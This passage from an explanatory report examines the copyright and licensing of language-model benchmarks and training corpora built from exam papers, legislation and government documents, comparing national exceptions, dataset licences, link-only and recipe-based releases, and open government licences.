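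The team could do more of the copying in Japan, where a member could download the papers directly from the ministry's website and prepare the records on a Japanese server. But anyone in Colombo who saves a working copy still makes it in Sri Lanka, so the people who read Sinhala and can check the questions for accuracy would have the weaker legal position. Biga similarly argues that countries with laws that restrict data mining lose the chance to develop models that understand their own languages and cultures. Sri Lanka's open-ended fair use rule may avoid that result, but researchers there cannot be as confident as researchers in Japan that their copying is legal.

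Article 30-4 gives the upload little protection. The team wants to help other researchers, but it also knows that pupils can read and learn from the questions. Japan's cultural agency considers the article inapplicable when enjoyment is one of the user's purposes. The ministry could also argue that the team has made the ministry's papers available in Sri Lanka, where the pupils are.

The table gives the likely position for a company that trains a commercial model on the published dataset.

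| Place of training | Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Article 30-4 | Lawful, unless the ministry restricts the papers or sells them for analysis |
| Singapore | Section 244 | Lawful if the company has lawful access and does not know that the upload infringed |
| Germany | EU article 4 | Probably lawful if the source is lawful and the ministry has not opted out |
| United Kingdom | Section 29A | The exception does not apply, so the company needs a licence |
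| United States | Fair use | Depends on the facts, but earlier rulings favour general-purpose models |
| Sri Lanka | Section 11 | Uncertain |

In the German case, Article 4 requires the work to be lawfully accessible, and a file on a public website may not meet that condition if the uploader had no right to post it. Szpunar's examples of bad sources are pirate sites, which a university's benchmark hardly resembles, but downloading the papers from the ministry is safer.

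A company that trains a model in Japan must still follow European rules if it wants to sell the model in the EU. Under the AI Act, any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and the Act's recitals apply this duty wherever the training took place. Slaughter and May explains that the duty aims to stop developers gaining an advantage from countries with weaker copyright rules. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

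*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) examines whether this duty improperly extends EU law beyond Europe's borders. The duty is regulatory and does not turn lawful copying in Japan into copyright infringement. But if a Japanese laboratory trains a model on Greek exam papers that the Greek ministry has opted out of mining, it may comply with Japanese copyright law and still have to explain its copying to the EU's AI Office before it can safely offer the model in Greece.

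## Under what licence can the dataset be released?

Dataset builders can license only the rights they hold. An exam board that owns its papers can permit a company to train on them, but a university team that copied the papers under a research exception cannot, because the exception gave it no rights to pass on. The team can still license whatever it wrote itself.

Many builders use a licence from Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes standard licences anyone can use for their work. Its CC BY 4.0 licence covers only rights that the licensor "has authority to license". If a builder puts CC BY on a file of exam questions, the licence covers the builder's labels but gives people who download the file no new right to copy the examiner's wording.

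A licence also cannot restrict text that has no copyright. If a builder put a non-commercial licence on a collection of Sri Lankan Acts, a company in Sri Lanka could still sell copies of the Acts.

### Source text, annotations and code

A dataset release usually contains source text, an annotation layer and some code, and the builder can choose different terms for each.

Code is the easiest part of a dataset release to license because the builder normally wrote it. Maheshwari and colleagues released IndicParam's code and annotation scripts under the MIT License, which allows almost any use. The licence does not cover the exam questions that the code loads.

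Builders may have less to license in the annotation layer than they assume. SinhalaMMLU records each question's subject, school grade, source, year and province, which are mostly facts. The correct answer usually comes from the official key. IndicParam also sorts its questions into six formats and marks whether each one tests knowledge of the language or of facts. This sorting took judgement, but copyright hardly protects a one-word label. It may protect an original selection or arrangement. A written explanation or a new question is much more clearly the builder's own work.

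Builders also need to own the annotations to license them. IndicParam's annotators earned $1 for every ten questions. Under Indian law, freelancers normally keep the copyright in what they write unless they assign it in writing, whereas an employer owns what its employees write for their jobs. A team that uses volunteers or freelancers should therefore get them to agree to the licence before publishing the dataset.

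American law gives no copyright to material that a machine produced without human authorship. If a model wrote all of a dataset's labels, the builder may have no copyright in them to license in the United States. Users can then copy the labels freely, whatever the licence terms.

The table shows what four common licences allow people to do with material the licensor owns. Of these, only CC BY and MIT are open in the strict sense.

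| Licence | Commercial use | Publishing an altered version | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY 4.0 | Yes | Yes | Credit the licensor and indicate changes |
| CC BY-NC 4.0 | No | Yes, non-commercially | The same |
| CC BY-ND 4.0 | Yes | No | Credit the licensor |
| MIT | Yes | Yes | Keep the copyright and licence notices |

### What four datasets chose

Pramodya and colleagues promise to release SinhalaMMLU under an open licence but don't name it, so users have to look for it on the dataset's hosting page. Users should save a copy of the terms when they download the file, since a dataset's builder can change the stated licence later. An open licence could cover the team's own contributions, such as its list of 1,608 questions that depend on Sri Lankan culture, but not the education ministry's questions unless the ministry agreed.

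IndicParam is released under CC BY 4.0. Its builders ask users to credit both their paper and the UGC-NET exam. Credit is good practice, but it does not replace permission from the exam's owner.

*KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a CC BY-ND ("no derivatives") licence for its benchmark of Korean exam questions, most of them from professional qualification tests. Another laboratory may use the questions commercially and share them unchanged, in whole or in part, but may not publish a translated or corrected version. This helps to keep scores comparable, because everyone tests on the same wording. It also stops outsiders from publishing corrections, and the builders had to modify 741 questions themselves after users reported problems.

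The no-derivatives condition also limits what researchers can share from an experiment. The SinhalaMMLU team, for example, deleted one wrong option from each of the hardest questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose by about six percentage points. A team could run the same experiment on KMMLU and report the scores, but publishing the altered questions would breach the licence, at least if KMMLU's builders hold rights in the original questions.

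Son and colleagues went further than most dataset builders to remove text they could not license. They dropped exams with restrictive terms, mainly in medicine and finance, and questions that quoted Korean literature, which left gaps in the benchmark's coverage. They also checked all 35,030 test questions by hand and replaced 147, including some that contained copyrighted material.

The 208,522 training questions were too many to check by hand, so the team removed sources that the manual review had shown to be private and pages with copyright information in the header or footer. If the training set had needed replacements at the same rate as the test set, about 875 of its questions would have been affected. This is only a rough estimate, since the two sets differ and the team filtered both. Searching for notices also misses protected works that carry none.

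*Sri Lanka Document Datasets* (Senaratna, 2025) applies the broadest licence to the most varied material. The collection contains 26 datasets, which held 299,131 documents by October 2026. Software adds new documents every day and stores the original web page or PDF with the extracted text. All the repositories are under the MIT License, and Senaratna says users can build on them without "restrictive terms or commercial barriers". In the licensing section, Senaratna does not discuss who owns the source documents.

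| Documents | Number | Likely copyright position in Sri Lanka | Effect of the MIT License on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, bills, gazettes and judgments | 135,387 | Mostly free as official texts | None needed |
| News items | 132,830 | Usually owned by the publisher or writer | None without their permission |
| Publications of the state's textbook department | 1,426 | Probably protected | None without permission |
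| Cabinet decisions, press releases, parliamentary debates, forecasts and official reports | 29,488 | Varies, and often unsettled | None without permission if protected |

News makes up 44% of the collection. The Berne Convention does not protect "news of the day", but this phrase is usually understood to mean the facts, so a reporter's account of a cabinet meeting can still be under copyright. A company that relied on the MIT label to train on all 299,131 documents would have a sound legal position on most of the legal texts, though not because of the label. For the news, it would need permission from the publishers or a copyright exception that covers its own use.

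The MIT License was also written for software. It grants rights in "the Software" and its documentation, and does not mention the European database right, which CC BY 4.0 expressly covers. MIT is a poor choice for newspaper articles, though it suits Senaratna's crawling and parsing code.

### When the licence is broader than the legal argument

Some builders justify their copying as research but then choose a licence that allows commercial use. IndicParam, for example, is meant for non-commercial research but is licensed under CC BY. This weakens the builders' defence, because a court could treat the licence as evidence against their claim that the upload was for non-commercial research. The problem is most serious in countries such as the United Kingdom, where the research exception applies only to non-commercial purposes.

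The licence may also create a further liability, because in many countries authorising someone else to infringe is itself infringement. In *CBS Songs v. Amstrad* (1988), Britain's House of Lords defined authorisation as the "grant or purported grant" of the right to do something. On that definition, a builder who purports to license an exam board's wording could be liable when a user relies on the licence. The Indian and Sri Lankan statutes also give the owner the exclusive right to authorise copying. This argument is largely untested for dataset licences, and a clear statement that the licence excludes the source text would largely answer it.

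Suppose a company trains a commercial tutoring model on IndicParam. If the company gives credit, the CC BY licence protects it against a copyright claim by the builders over their labels. However, the builders also request non-commercial use in their paper, which makes this protection less certain, so a careful company would ask them which statement they meant.

The dataset's licence gives a company no defence if the National Testing Agency, or whoever owns the questions, sues it for training on them. The company would need its own copyright exception for commercial training, or a licence from the owner.

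Good faith would help only a little. Infringement does not normally require intent, although innocence can reduce the damages. In the United States, a court may reduce statutory damages, which are fixed sums that an owner can claim without proving a loss, to $200 per work if the infringer had no reason to suspect a problem. But the IndicParam paper reports that the exam website has no explicit licence for redistribution, so a company that had read the paper could hardly claim it had no reason to suspect one.

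Any damages the company owes may still be modest. In the United States, an owner generally cannot claim statutory damages unless it registered the work there before the infringement began, and few foreign exam authorities are likely to have done so. Without registration, the authority would have to prove its losses or the company's profits from the infringement. It could also ask a court to stop the use, which might cost the company more than the damages.

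The company would probably have no claim against the builders if it lost. CC BY and MIT both offer the material without warranties, including any warranty that it does not infringe someone else's rights. The company would need a separate contract promising compensation, and a university team that gives away a dataset has little reason to sign one.

### How often licence labels are wrong

A company that checks only the licence label on a hosting site takes a considerable risk. *The Data Provenance Initiative*, a 2023 audit of more than 1,800 AI text datasets, found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of them and that more than half of the labels they did give were wrong. Many wrong labels were more permissive than the creators had intended.

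Even a correct licence label may not account for the material used to build a dataset. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (2025), from the AI research division of the South Korean company LG, traced 2,852 datasets back to their sources. All had licences that appeared to allow commercial use, but the paper concluded that only 605 (21%) could lawfully be used that way.

These audits address different problems. Comparing a hosting site's label with the dataset builder's choice can show that someone copied the label incorrectly, but it would not flag a CC BY label on exam text if the builder chose CC BY. An auditor has to ask who owned the exam to find that mistake. Source tracing can reveal more, but only if the original websites state their terms, and many ministries state none.

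### Open or non-commercial?

The first argument for an open licence is reproducibility. If anyone may copy a benchmark, other laboratories can check a published score on the same questions, and the benchmark can remain available if its first host closes. Laboratories can also correct mistakes and build new tests from it without asking permission.

Open licences matter even more for languages with little digital text. Maheshwari and colleagues found about 4.5 billion words in IndicParam's 11 languages in FineWeb2, a web corpus of about 3 trillion words. That is 0.15% of the corpus, although some 280 million people speak these languages. Santali has 7.7 million speakers but only 800,000 words in the corpus, enough for perhaps ten ordinary books. A few thousand carefully checked exam questions are a significant resource in such a language.

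If builders cannot share real exam questions, other researchers may have to use translated English benchmarks, which are a poor substitute. Pramodya and colleagues asked two Sinhala speakers to rate the language of 100 science questions from SinhalaMMLU and 100 from a translated benchmark. On a 100-point scale, the original questions scored 97 for naturalness and the translated ones 71. For instance, the translation spelled out the English word "plasmolysis" in Sinhala letters, although the school curriculum has its own term.

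Supporters of non-commercial licences can reply that such licences keep reuse closer to the purpose that justified the copying. This may reassure a ministry that gives its papers to pupils for free but does not want a company to sell them. In a fair use case, it may also help the builder argue that the copying does little harm to the market for the original papers.

The first drawback is that a non-commercial licence may deter companies, which include many of the organisations best placed to improve models in neglected languages. CC BY-NC 4.0 defines non-commercial use as use "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". A company that tests its chatbot in Sinhala before launch might fall outside that definition, even if the benchmark's builders hoped for such tests. Its lawyers may advise it to skip the test, which would leave it with less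 evidence of how badly its product serves Sinhala speakers.

Courts sometimes read the non-commercial restriction narrowly. In *Great Minds v. FedEx Office* (2018), a publisher had released a mathematics curriculum under a Creative Commons non-commercial licence. School districts paid FedEx to photocopy it, and the publisher sued FedEx for copying at a profit. A federal appeals court ruled for FedEx because FedEx was acting for schools whose own use was non-commercial. By the same reasoning, a university could probably pay a cloud company to run its experiments on a non-commercial dataset.

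A non-commercial licence also restricts companies less than builders may expect. Under Creative Commons licences, users need not comply with the terms where a copyright exception permits the use. If fair use or Japan's article 30-4 covers a company's training, the non-commercial term does not make that training an infringement. A signed access agreement can give builders more control because it also binds the company by contract, provided national law lets a contract restrict the use.

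These arguments concern material that the builder owns. Neither an open nor a non-commercial licence from the builder gives users permission to use a ministry's protected text. CC BY is therefore usually the better choice for the annotations, since restricting the builder's own labels does little to protect the ministry. Builders who worry about the exam text should limit how they distribute it.

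### Publishing links instead of text

A builder can publish annotations together with links to the source documents. The German academic corpus RefinedGAW takes this approach. Idahl and colleagues license its index under CC BY 4.0 and state that the licence does not cover the linked documents. Their download software has a separate open licence, Apache 2.0.

The index is valuable even without the text. A model labelled each document for 18 properties, including subject, quality and intended audience. The labelling took about 2,000 hours on H100s, a type of AI chip. Researchers can use the labels to select, say, advanced mathematics and download only those pages. They only need to repeat the labelling for pages that have changed.

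Publishing links also lets owners refuse text and data mining later. Some of the crawls date from 2012, before websites had machine-readable ways to refuse it. Idahl and colleagues cannot apply later refusals to copies they already hold, so their software checks each site's current robots.txt file before it downloads anything. A ministry that blocks crawlers today can therefore stop new users of the tool from fetching its pages, which it could not do if the full text were already on Hugging Face.

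The main drawback is that users cannot rebuild the corpus exactly, partly because pages are lost or altered and partly because text-recognition software can produce different text from the same file. More than half of the PDFs that Idahl and colleagues could download again were identical to the archived files, but the software produced the same text from only 36% of those identical files.

### Publishing instructions for rebuilding the questions

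Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) avoid much of that problem in *JFinBench*, a benchmark of 321 examples from six Japanese finance exams. They checked the terms for each exam and its answer key separately, and they host the material where the terms allow it. Otherwise, they publish a "recipe", a set of instructions that contains no exam text but explains how to copy passages from the exam board's own PDF and format them.

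The recipes copy text already stored in a PDF, so they should give the same result every time if the file has not changed. A hash, a short code computed from the text, lets users confirm they have rebuilt each example correctly. Two laboratories can therefore test models on identical questions without the builders distributing those questions.

| Exam | Examples | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
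| Public accountant | 93 | Hosted | Hosted |
| Tax accountant | 40 | Hosted | Recipe |
| Financial planner | 65 | Hosted | Hosted for 50, recipe for 15 |
| Bank counter services | 66 | Hosted | Hosted |
| Two bookkeeping exams | 57 | Recipe | Recipe |

Exam answers need a separate licence check from the questions. For the tax accountant exam, the National Tax Agency publishes the questions under a government licence that permits reuse, but the team took the answers from TAC, a private school that prepares candidates for the exam and reserves all its rights. A dataset builder who assumed that the government licence covered both would have republished TAC's answers without permission.

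Sugiura and colleagues warn that a recipe "grants no permission to use the source materials". Each user needs a licence or an exception for the copy they make with the recipe. In Japan, article 30-4 may provide an exception for testing a model.

This method would be harder to use for SinhalaMMLU. Its annotators worked from text that recognition software had extracted, and many older exam papers are scans with no stored text to copy. A recipe could still identify question 14 of a particular paper, but it would have to include the annotators' corrections, which might reproduce some of the paper's wording.

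### Restricting access to the text

A third option is to publish the annotations and show the source text only to approved people. *Babbar26 main × genre* (Bournonville, Levy and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,111 ordinary web pages from 1,006 domains. It states that the pages belong to the site owners, and it licenses only the annotations and the annotation guide, under CC BY-NC 4.0. The archived pages are restricted files on Zenodo, a research repository. Academic researchers may request them for non-commercial research, and site owners may ask for a page to be left out of later versions.

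The annotations make this separation easier because they mark a page's main content by its position in the page's structure, without copying the words. An exam benchmark could similarly attach each label to a paper, year and question number. The builder could then publish the labels openly even if the questions had to stay private.

Restricted access is easier to justify as research than a public download, but the builder still needs a legal basis because sending a file to an approved researcher makes a copy. Company and independent researchers may be unable to get the data. Someone also has to keep answering access requests after the project's funding ends.

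### Saying what the licence leaves out

Builders who publish the full text can at least say which parts their licence covers. A single licence label is particularly misleading for a dataset with many sources. Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026), in *SABER-MATH*, assembled about 150,000 mathematics problems from an online forum, 35,000 from competitions and 115,000 from an existing dataset. Removing 17,000 duplicates left 283,000 problems with solutions. Forum members, competition organisers and the builders of the existing dataset may all have rights in that corpus.

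Removing duplicates can also hide where a problem came from. When the same problem appeared in several places, Georgiev and colleagues preferred the official competition's copy, then the existing dataset's, then the forum's. This order is sensible for quality, but the copy a builder keeps may carry different terms from the one it discards, and neither set of terms proves who wrote the problem. A builder can preserve the evidence of a problem's origin by recording every source where it appeared.

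The team's own contribution is easier to separate. The team chose 1,000 problems as queries, paired each with 150 candidates, and used AI models to rate how relevant each candidate was. It could publish the identifiers and ratings without the problems, but people would need the problems to run the benchmark.

For a ministry's exam papers, a useful statement would name the owner if known, identify the exception the builder relied on, and say that the licence covers only the labels and code. Hugging Face lets builders choose "other" in the licence field and link to their own terms, so they need not apply CC BY to the whole file. They should repeat the statement inside the download, because people often copy a dataset without its web page.

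## Can a dataset builder do without an exception?

Some builders avoid copyright exceptions. They ask the owner for written permission, use documents a government has already licensed to everyone, or collect only text in the public domain or under an open licence. This gives users firmer rights than a research exception could, but the builder usually gets less material or more conditions.

### Asking the owner

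TIDE is a benchmark of 644 Bangladeshi customs documents from the website of the National Board of Revenue, where anyone can download them without an account or payment. Sobhani and colleagues read the site's terms of use, dated May 2012, which state that the material is under copyright. The terms allow other sites to link to the material, but they describe the website as a resource for individual use and grant no right to redistribute documents in bulk.

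The team therefore asked the board, which gave written permission to use the documents for academic research and to publish the resulting dataset. Sobhani and colleagues call this permission "the legal basis of the release". They also mention Bangladesh's Right to Information Act 2009 and an exemption for reproducing certain government works, but because they have permission, they don't have to rely on either.

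Permission is most useful for uploading the dataset, which research exceptions often don't cover. If the revenue board agreed to publication, no court has to decide whether it was fair. But the board may not have authority to license the three Acts of Parliament in the collection. The same question arises for any document that one public body wrote and another hosts.

The board's permission covers only research, so the team released the data under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and requires adaptations to carry the same licence. This is close to the board's condition but not identical, because a volunteer who used the data in a free app for importers would be using it non-commercially but not for research. Sobhani and colleagues say the customs clauses remain government material, redistributed under the board's permission. A cautious user would therefore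 use the clauses only for research.

The restriction affects the companies with the most reason to use TIDE. Even with the relevant documents in the prompt, the best of the nine models that Sobhani and colleagues tested averaged 68.5%. When the prompt also contained a false statement about which version of a rule applied, no model scored above 28%. A firm selling a customs assistant would want to fix such errors, but would have to go back to the board before training its product on the data.

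The State Bar of California and three South Korean universities set similar limits for *RefineBench*, allowing its builders to use the exams "exclusively for research purposes". Law makes up 14% of the benchmark's 1,000 problems and the humanities and social sciences 19%, so as much as a third of the benchmark may depend on those permissions.

The team used AI models to translate the Korean questions into English and to turn charts into written descriptions, then tested 34 models, many of which run on a company's servers. A letter that simply allows researchers to "use" an exam may not clearly cover several of these steps. It would be better to ask separately about translation, publication, sending the questions to AI companies, and training, and to ask who owns any quoted passages, since the Korean questions include reading texts.

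Written permission works well when there are only a few owners. A benchmark of exams from 18 countries might need dozens of letters in many languages, and an agency that has never had such a request may not reply, which leaves the builder without permission. In the United States, a builder who is refused can still argue fair use, because the Supreme Court said in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) that a refusal of permission does not weigh against it.

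### Using a government licence

A government can license its documents to the public in advance, so that dataset builders don't have to write for permission. The UK's Open Government Licence (OGL), version 3.0, lets anyone copy, publish and adapt the information it covers, commercially or not, if they acknowledge the source. Japan's Public Data License (PDL) 1.0, issued by its Digital Agency in 2024, and Taiwan's Open Government Data License (OGDL), from 2015, give similar permission. All three are compatible with CC BY 4.0.

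The Korea Open Government License (KOGL) has four original types, all of which require attribution. Type 1 adds no other restriction, type 2 forbids commercial use, type 3 forbids changes, and type 4 forbids both. A dataset builder therefore can't tell what uses of a KOGL document are permitted without knowing which type applies.

| Licence | Publish the text in a dataset | Train a commercial model | Main gap or risk |
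|---|---|---|---|
| UK OGL 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Excludes personal data, most logos and third-party material |
| Japan PDL 1.0 | Yes, with edits marked | Yes | Users must clear third-party rights themselves |
| Taiwan OGDL 1.0 | Yes | Yes | A user who omits the attribution loses the licence retroactively |
| KOGL type 1 | Yes | Yes | Excludes third-party material |
| KOGL type 2 | Non-commercially | No | The same |
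| KOGL type 3 | Unchanged only | Disputed | The same |
| KOGL type 4 | Unchanged and non-commercially | No | The same |

The answers on training are "yes" because the permissions are broad. A licence to copy and adapt a document for any purpose covers copying it to train a model, even if its drafters never thought of AI. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about Creative Commons licences, which commonly allow use of a work "in all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised".

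It is harder to tell whether KOGL type 3 permits training. A developer who trains on a document does not publish an altered version of it, but someone who regards the model itself as an adaptation would say that the licence forbids training.

Attribution is easy in a dataset, where each record can include its source. It is much harder in a model's answers because, as Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge, tracing an answer back to the text that influenced it is still a research problem. A developer can publish a list of sources with the model, but it is largely untested whether that satisfies licences written for reports and websites.

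The OGL does not restrict computational analysis, but the Open Justice Licence, which covers judgments on the National Archives' website, requires a separate application for it. A developer may therefore train on a British statute under the OGL but need further permission to train on a judgment that interprets it. Even specialists can misread these licences. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025), which describes a training corpus made mostly of legal, government and financial documents, states incorrectly that both restrict computational analysis. Its corpus nevertheless includes 219,190 documents of UK legislation under the OGL, which the paper lists as compatible with CC BY.

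### Combining several licences

*EuraGovExam*, a benchmark of more than 8,000 civil service exam questions, contains material under several of these licences. Each question is an image cut from the original page. The Japanese questions are under PDL 1.0, the Taiwanese ones under the OGDL, and the EU's official samples generally under CC BY 4.0. The Korean questions are under KOGL only where the builders could confirm it, and the paper doesn't specify which type. The Indian questions have no named licence.

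The builders intend the dataset mainly for non-commercial research and tell anyone with other plans to check each region's rules. This is cautious, but it leaves commercial users to work out the rules themselves, even though licences in three of the five regions allow commercial use.

A builder can make that sorting easier by recording the licence with every question. Salazar, Fernández Burda and colleagues (2025) did this in *Kaleidoscope* for 20,911 exam questions in 18 languages. Volunteers noted the licence of each source. Two people then independently checked every exam, including whether its licence allowed distribution, and the team kept only the exams both approved. The licence is one of 17 fields stored with each question, so a company could select the questions it may use commercially.

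The method is only as reliable as the information on the source website. Salazar and colleagues took exams from question banks and other public repositories as well as government sites. A repository can put an open licence on an exam it does not own, and two careful checkers might both accept that licence.

### Using only open text

KL3M and the Common Pile are training corpora whose builders tried to avoid this problem by choosing sources strictly. Bommarito and colleagues apply three tests in order, and a document has to pass only one. They first ask whether the document was free of copyright from the start, as US federal works are. If it wasn't, they ask whether it has since entered the public domain. If it is still under copyright, they ask whether its licence gives developers enough freedom to train on it.

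Kandpal and colleagues accept public domain text and text under any licence that meets the Open Definition, the Open Knowledge Foundation's standard for what counts as open. They leave out text generated by AI models trained on unlicensed material, because the legal status of such text is unsettled.

| | KL3M | Common Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 132 million documents | 8 terabytes of text |
| Number of sources | 16 | 30 |
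| CC BY | Only if attribution is practical | Yes |
| CC BY-SA | No | Yes |
| Non-commercial or no-derivatives licences | No | No |
| US government sources | Federal websites, regulations, court records, patents | 2.7 million documents from the Government Publishing Office, regulations, court decisions, patents |
| Other government sources | UK legislation, the EU's Official Journal | Debates of the UK's parliaments and assemblies |

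The Common Pile contains documents from the Government Publishing Office, the federal agency that distributes official US documents. These include the Federal Register (the daily journal of federal rules and notices), transcripts of congressional hearings, budget reports and economic indicators. The dataset also has 6.7 million court cases, and its second-largest source is patents, which go back to 1782.

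The two teams disagree about CC BY-SA, the licence that Wikipedia uses. The licence requires people who share an adaptation to use the same terms, and Bommarito and colleagues fear that this could bind a model trained on the text. They asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and it replied that a general notice to customers would not be enough to comply. They accept that the foundation's reading of the licence is not definitive, but they left Wikipedia out. Kandpal and colleagues included Wikipedia because share-alike terms meet the Open Definition.

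Both teams try to check where a licence comes from. Kandpal and colleagues warn of "license laundering", in which someone who doesn't own a work republishes it under an open licence. They searched web crawls for pages with a Creative Commons mark, checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, and kept the 537 where they could confirm that the licence applied to all the text. A mark may cover only one photograph, for example.

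KL3M has strict rules about what it includes, but the decision to include its largest source is open to doubt. That source is EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database of company filings, which supplies 56% of the documents and about 72% of the estimated tokens. Companies write these filings, so the rule that federal works have no copyright does not apply. Bommarito and colleagues rely instead on disclosure law and EDGAR's terms, which they think give the public sufficient rights. They may well be right, but a law that makes a company disclose its accounts does not obviously allow others to train a model on the wording of its filings.

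Bommarito and colleagues have a weaker argument for including documents from the Federal Depository Library Program, a network of libraries that hold official publications. They suggest that copyrighted material may enter the public domain when the government sends it to the programme. The statute they cite requires those libraries to let the public use the publications for free, but it has no provision for ending anyone's copyright. Most of the 319,248 documents that KL3M takes from the programme are probably free of copyright anyway, but a consultant's report among them might not be.

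### What strict selection leaves out

Models trained only on open text can perform well, at least at a small scale. Kandpal and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat the KL3M model on every test. It also beat models trained on ordinary web text in two tests of academic knowledge, but did clearly worse in three tests of everyday common sense. The researchers suggest that the Common Pile has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports. Government documents add little text of these kinds.

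They then trained two larger models, with 7 billion parameters each. The first used one trillion tokens and beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests. The second used two trillion tokens, so the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than either on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues stress that this comparison is unequal, but it shows how much more text other developers use. All of these models are small by the standards of 2026, so the experiments do not show whether open text would be enough for a leading model.

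The loss of countries and languages is more serious for anyone interested in public-sector documents. Bommarito and colleagues estimate that the EU's Official Journal supplies about 4% of KL3M's tokens and UK legislation less than 0.2%. Nearly all the rest comes from American sources. The Common Pile is mainly in English, and its team removed other languages before training models on it.

Both corpora's selection rules favour governments that give up their copyright or publish a clear licence, though neither corpus excludes a country by name. Sri Lankan statutes could pass the first KL3M test, but the country's exam papers would probably fail all three. The Bangladeshi customs orders would fail too, because the revenue board permits their use only for research.

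Leaving out unlicensed exams can remove some of a benchmark's most informative questions. India supplies 12.7% of *EuraGovExam*, or about 1,000 questions, and these are the ones with no named licence. All 28 models in the study failed the same 50 questions, 30 of which were Indian. A builder who dropped every unlicensed exam would lose those 30 questions, along with the evidence that models do badly on Indian exams.

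Licensing is only one reason for gaps in coverage. Salazar and colleagues include 2,000 questions in Portuguese but only 126 in Nepali, all of which need an image, and they don't report how many exams failed the licence check. *EuraGovExam* has nothing from Africa, the Middle East or Latin America, and its builders do not attribute this to licences. Other researchers would benefit if builders reported what they rejected and why, because a ministry might change its terms if it knew those terms had kept its language out of a benchmark.

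### What governments could change

The easiest reform is for public bodies to publish a licence. A board that is willing to give one research team written permission could post the same permission on its website for everyone to rely on. If it does not object to commercial use, it could adopt CC BY or a national equivalent and state explicitly that the licence covers AI training. Developers in countries with broad exceptions may be able to train on the documents anyway, so a ministry that publishes no licence may mainly deter cautious users, including universities in its own country.

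The EU's 2019 open data directive requires public bodies to let people reuse the documents it covers for commercial and non-commercial purposes. Any conditions on reuse must be objective, proportionate, non-discriminatory and justified by a public interest. A European revenue office would therefore struggle to justify a condition that limits reuse of its published customs rules to research.

The directive is less helpful for exams and textbooks because it excludes documents held by schools and material in which third parties hold rights. It may cover an exam paper held by an education ministry, but perhaps not if the paper includes copyrighted poetry.

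The strongest rules apply to "high-value datasets". Under a 2023 regulation, public bodies must release these for free, in machine-readable form, under CC BY 4.0 or less restrictive terms. The six categories are maps and other geographic data, the environment, weather, statistics, companies and transport. Laws, judgments and exam papers are not among them. The directive allows the European Commission to add categories, so the Commission could propose adding laws and past national exams without a new directive.

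In November 2025, the Commission also proposed moving the directive's rules into the Data Act and letting public bodies set special conditions and higher charges for very large companies. A ministry could then share its documents freely with universities and small firms while charging the biggest AI developers. But a licence that treats some users worse than others does not meet the Open Definition, so a corpus like the Common Pile would have to leave those documents out.

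Some governments have changed copyright law itself. Article 9 of Taiwan's Copyright Act denies copyright to questions from exams held under laws or regulations. A builder in Taiwan may therefore not need the OGDL to use the Taiwanese civil service questions in *EuraGovExam*. Article 24-2 of South Korea's Copyright Act lets people use published works without permission if the state or a local government owns all the economic rights, with exceptions for matters such as national security and privacy. Sri Lanka could settle the doubt about its school exams with a rule like Taiwan's.

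Neither reform removes the copyright in a poem or photograph that belongs to someone else. Only the body that sets the exam can deal with this easily, because it knows where each passage came from. England's Standards and Testing Agency, which runs national tests in primary schools, releases past papers under the OGL and has published reports that identify the third-party material in them. A dataset builder can use such a report to find and remove the protected passages. When an exam authority pays for a passage, it could also buy the right to publish it under an open licence after the exam. That would cost more than permission for a single sitting, but it would let researchers keep the reading questions.
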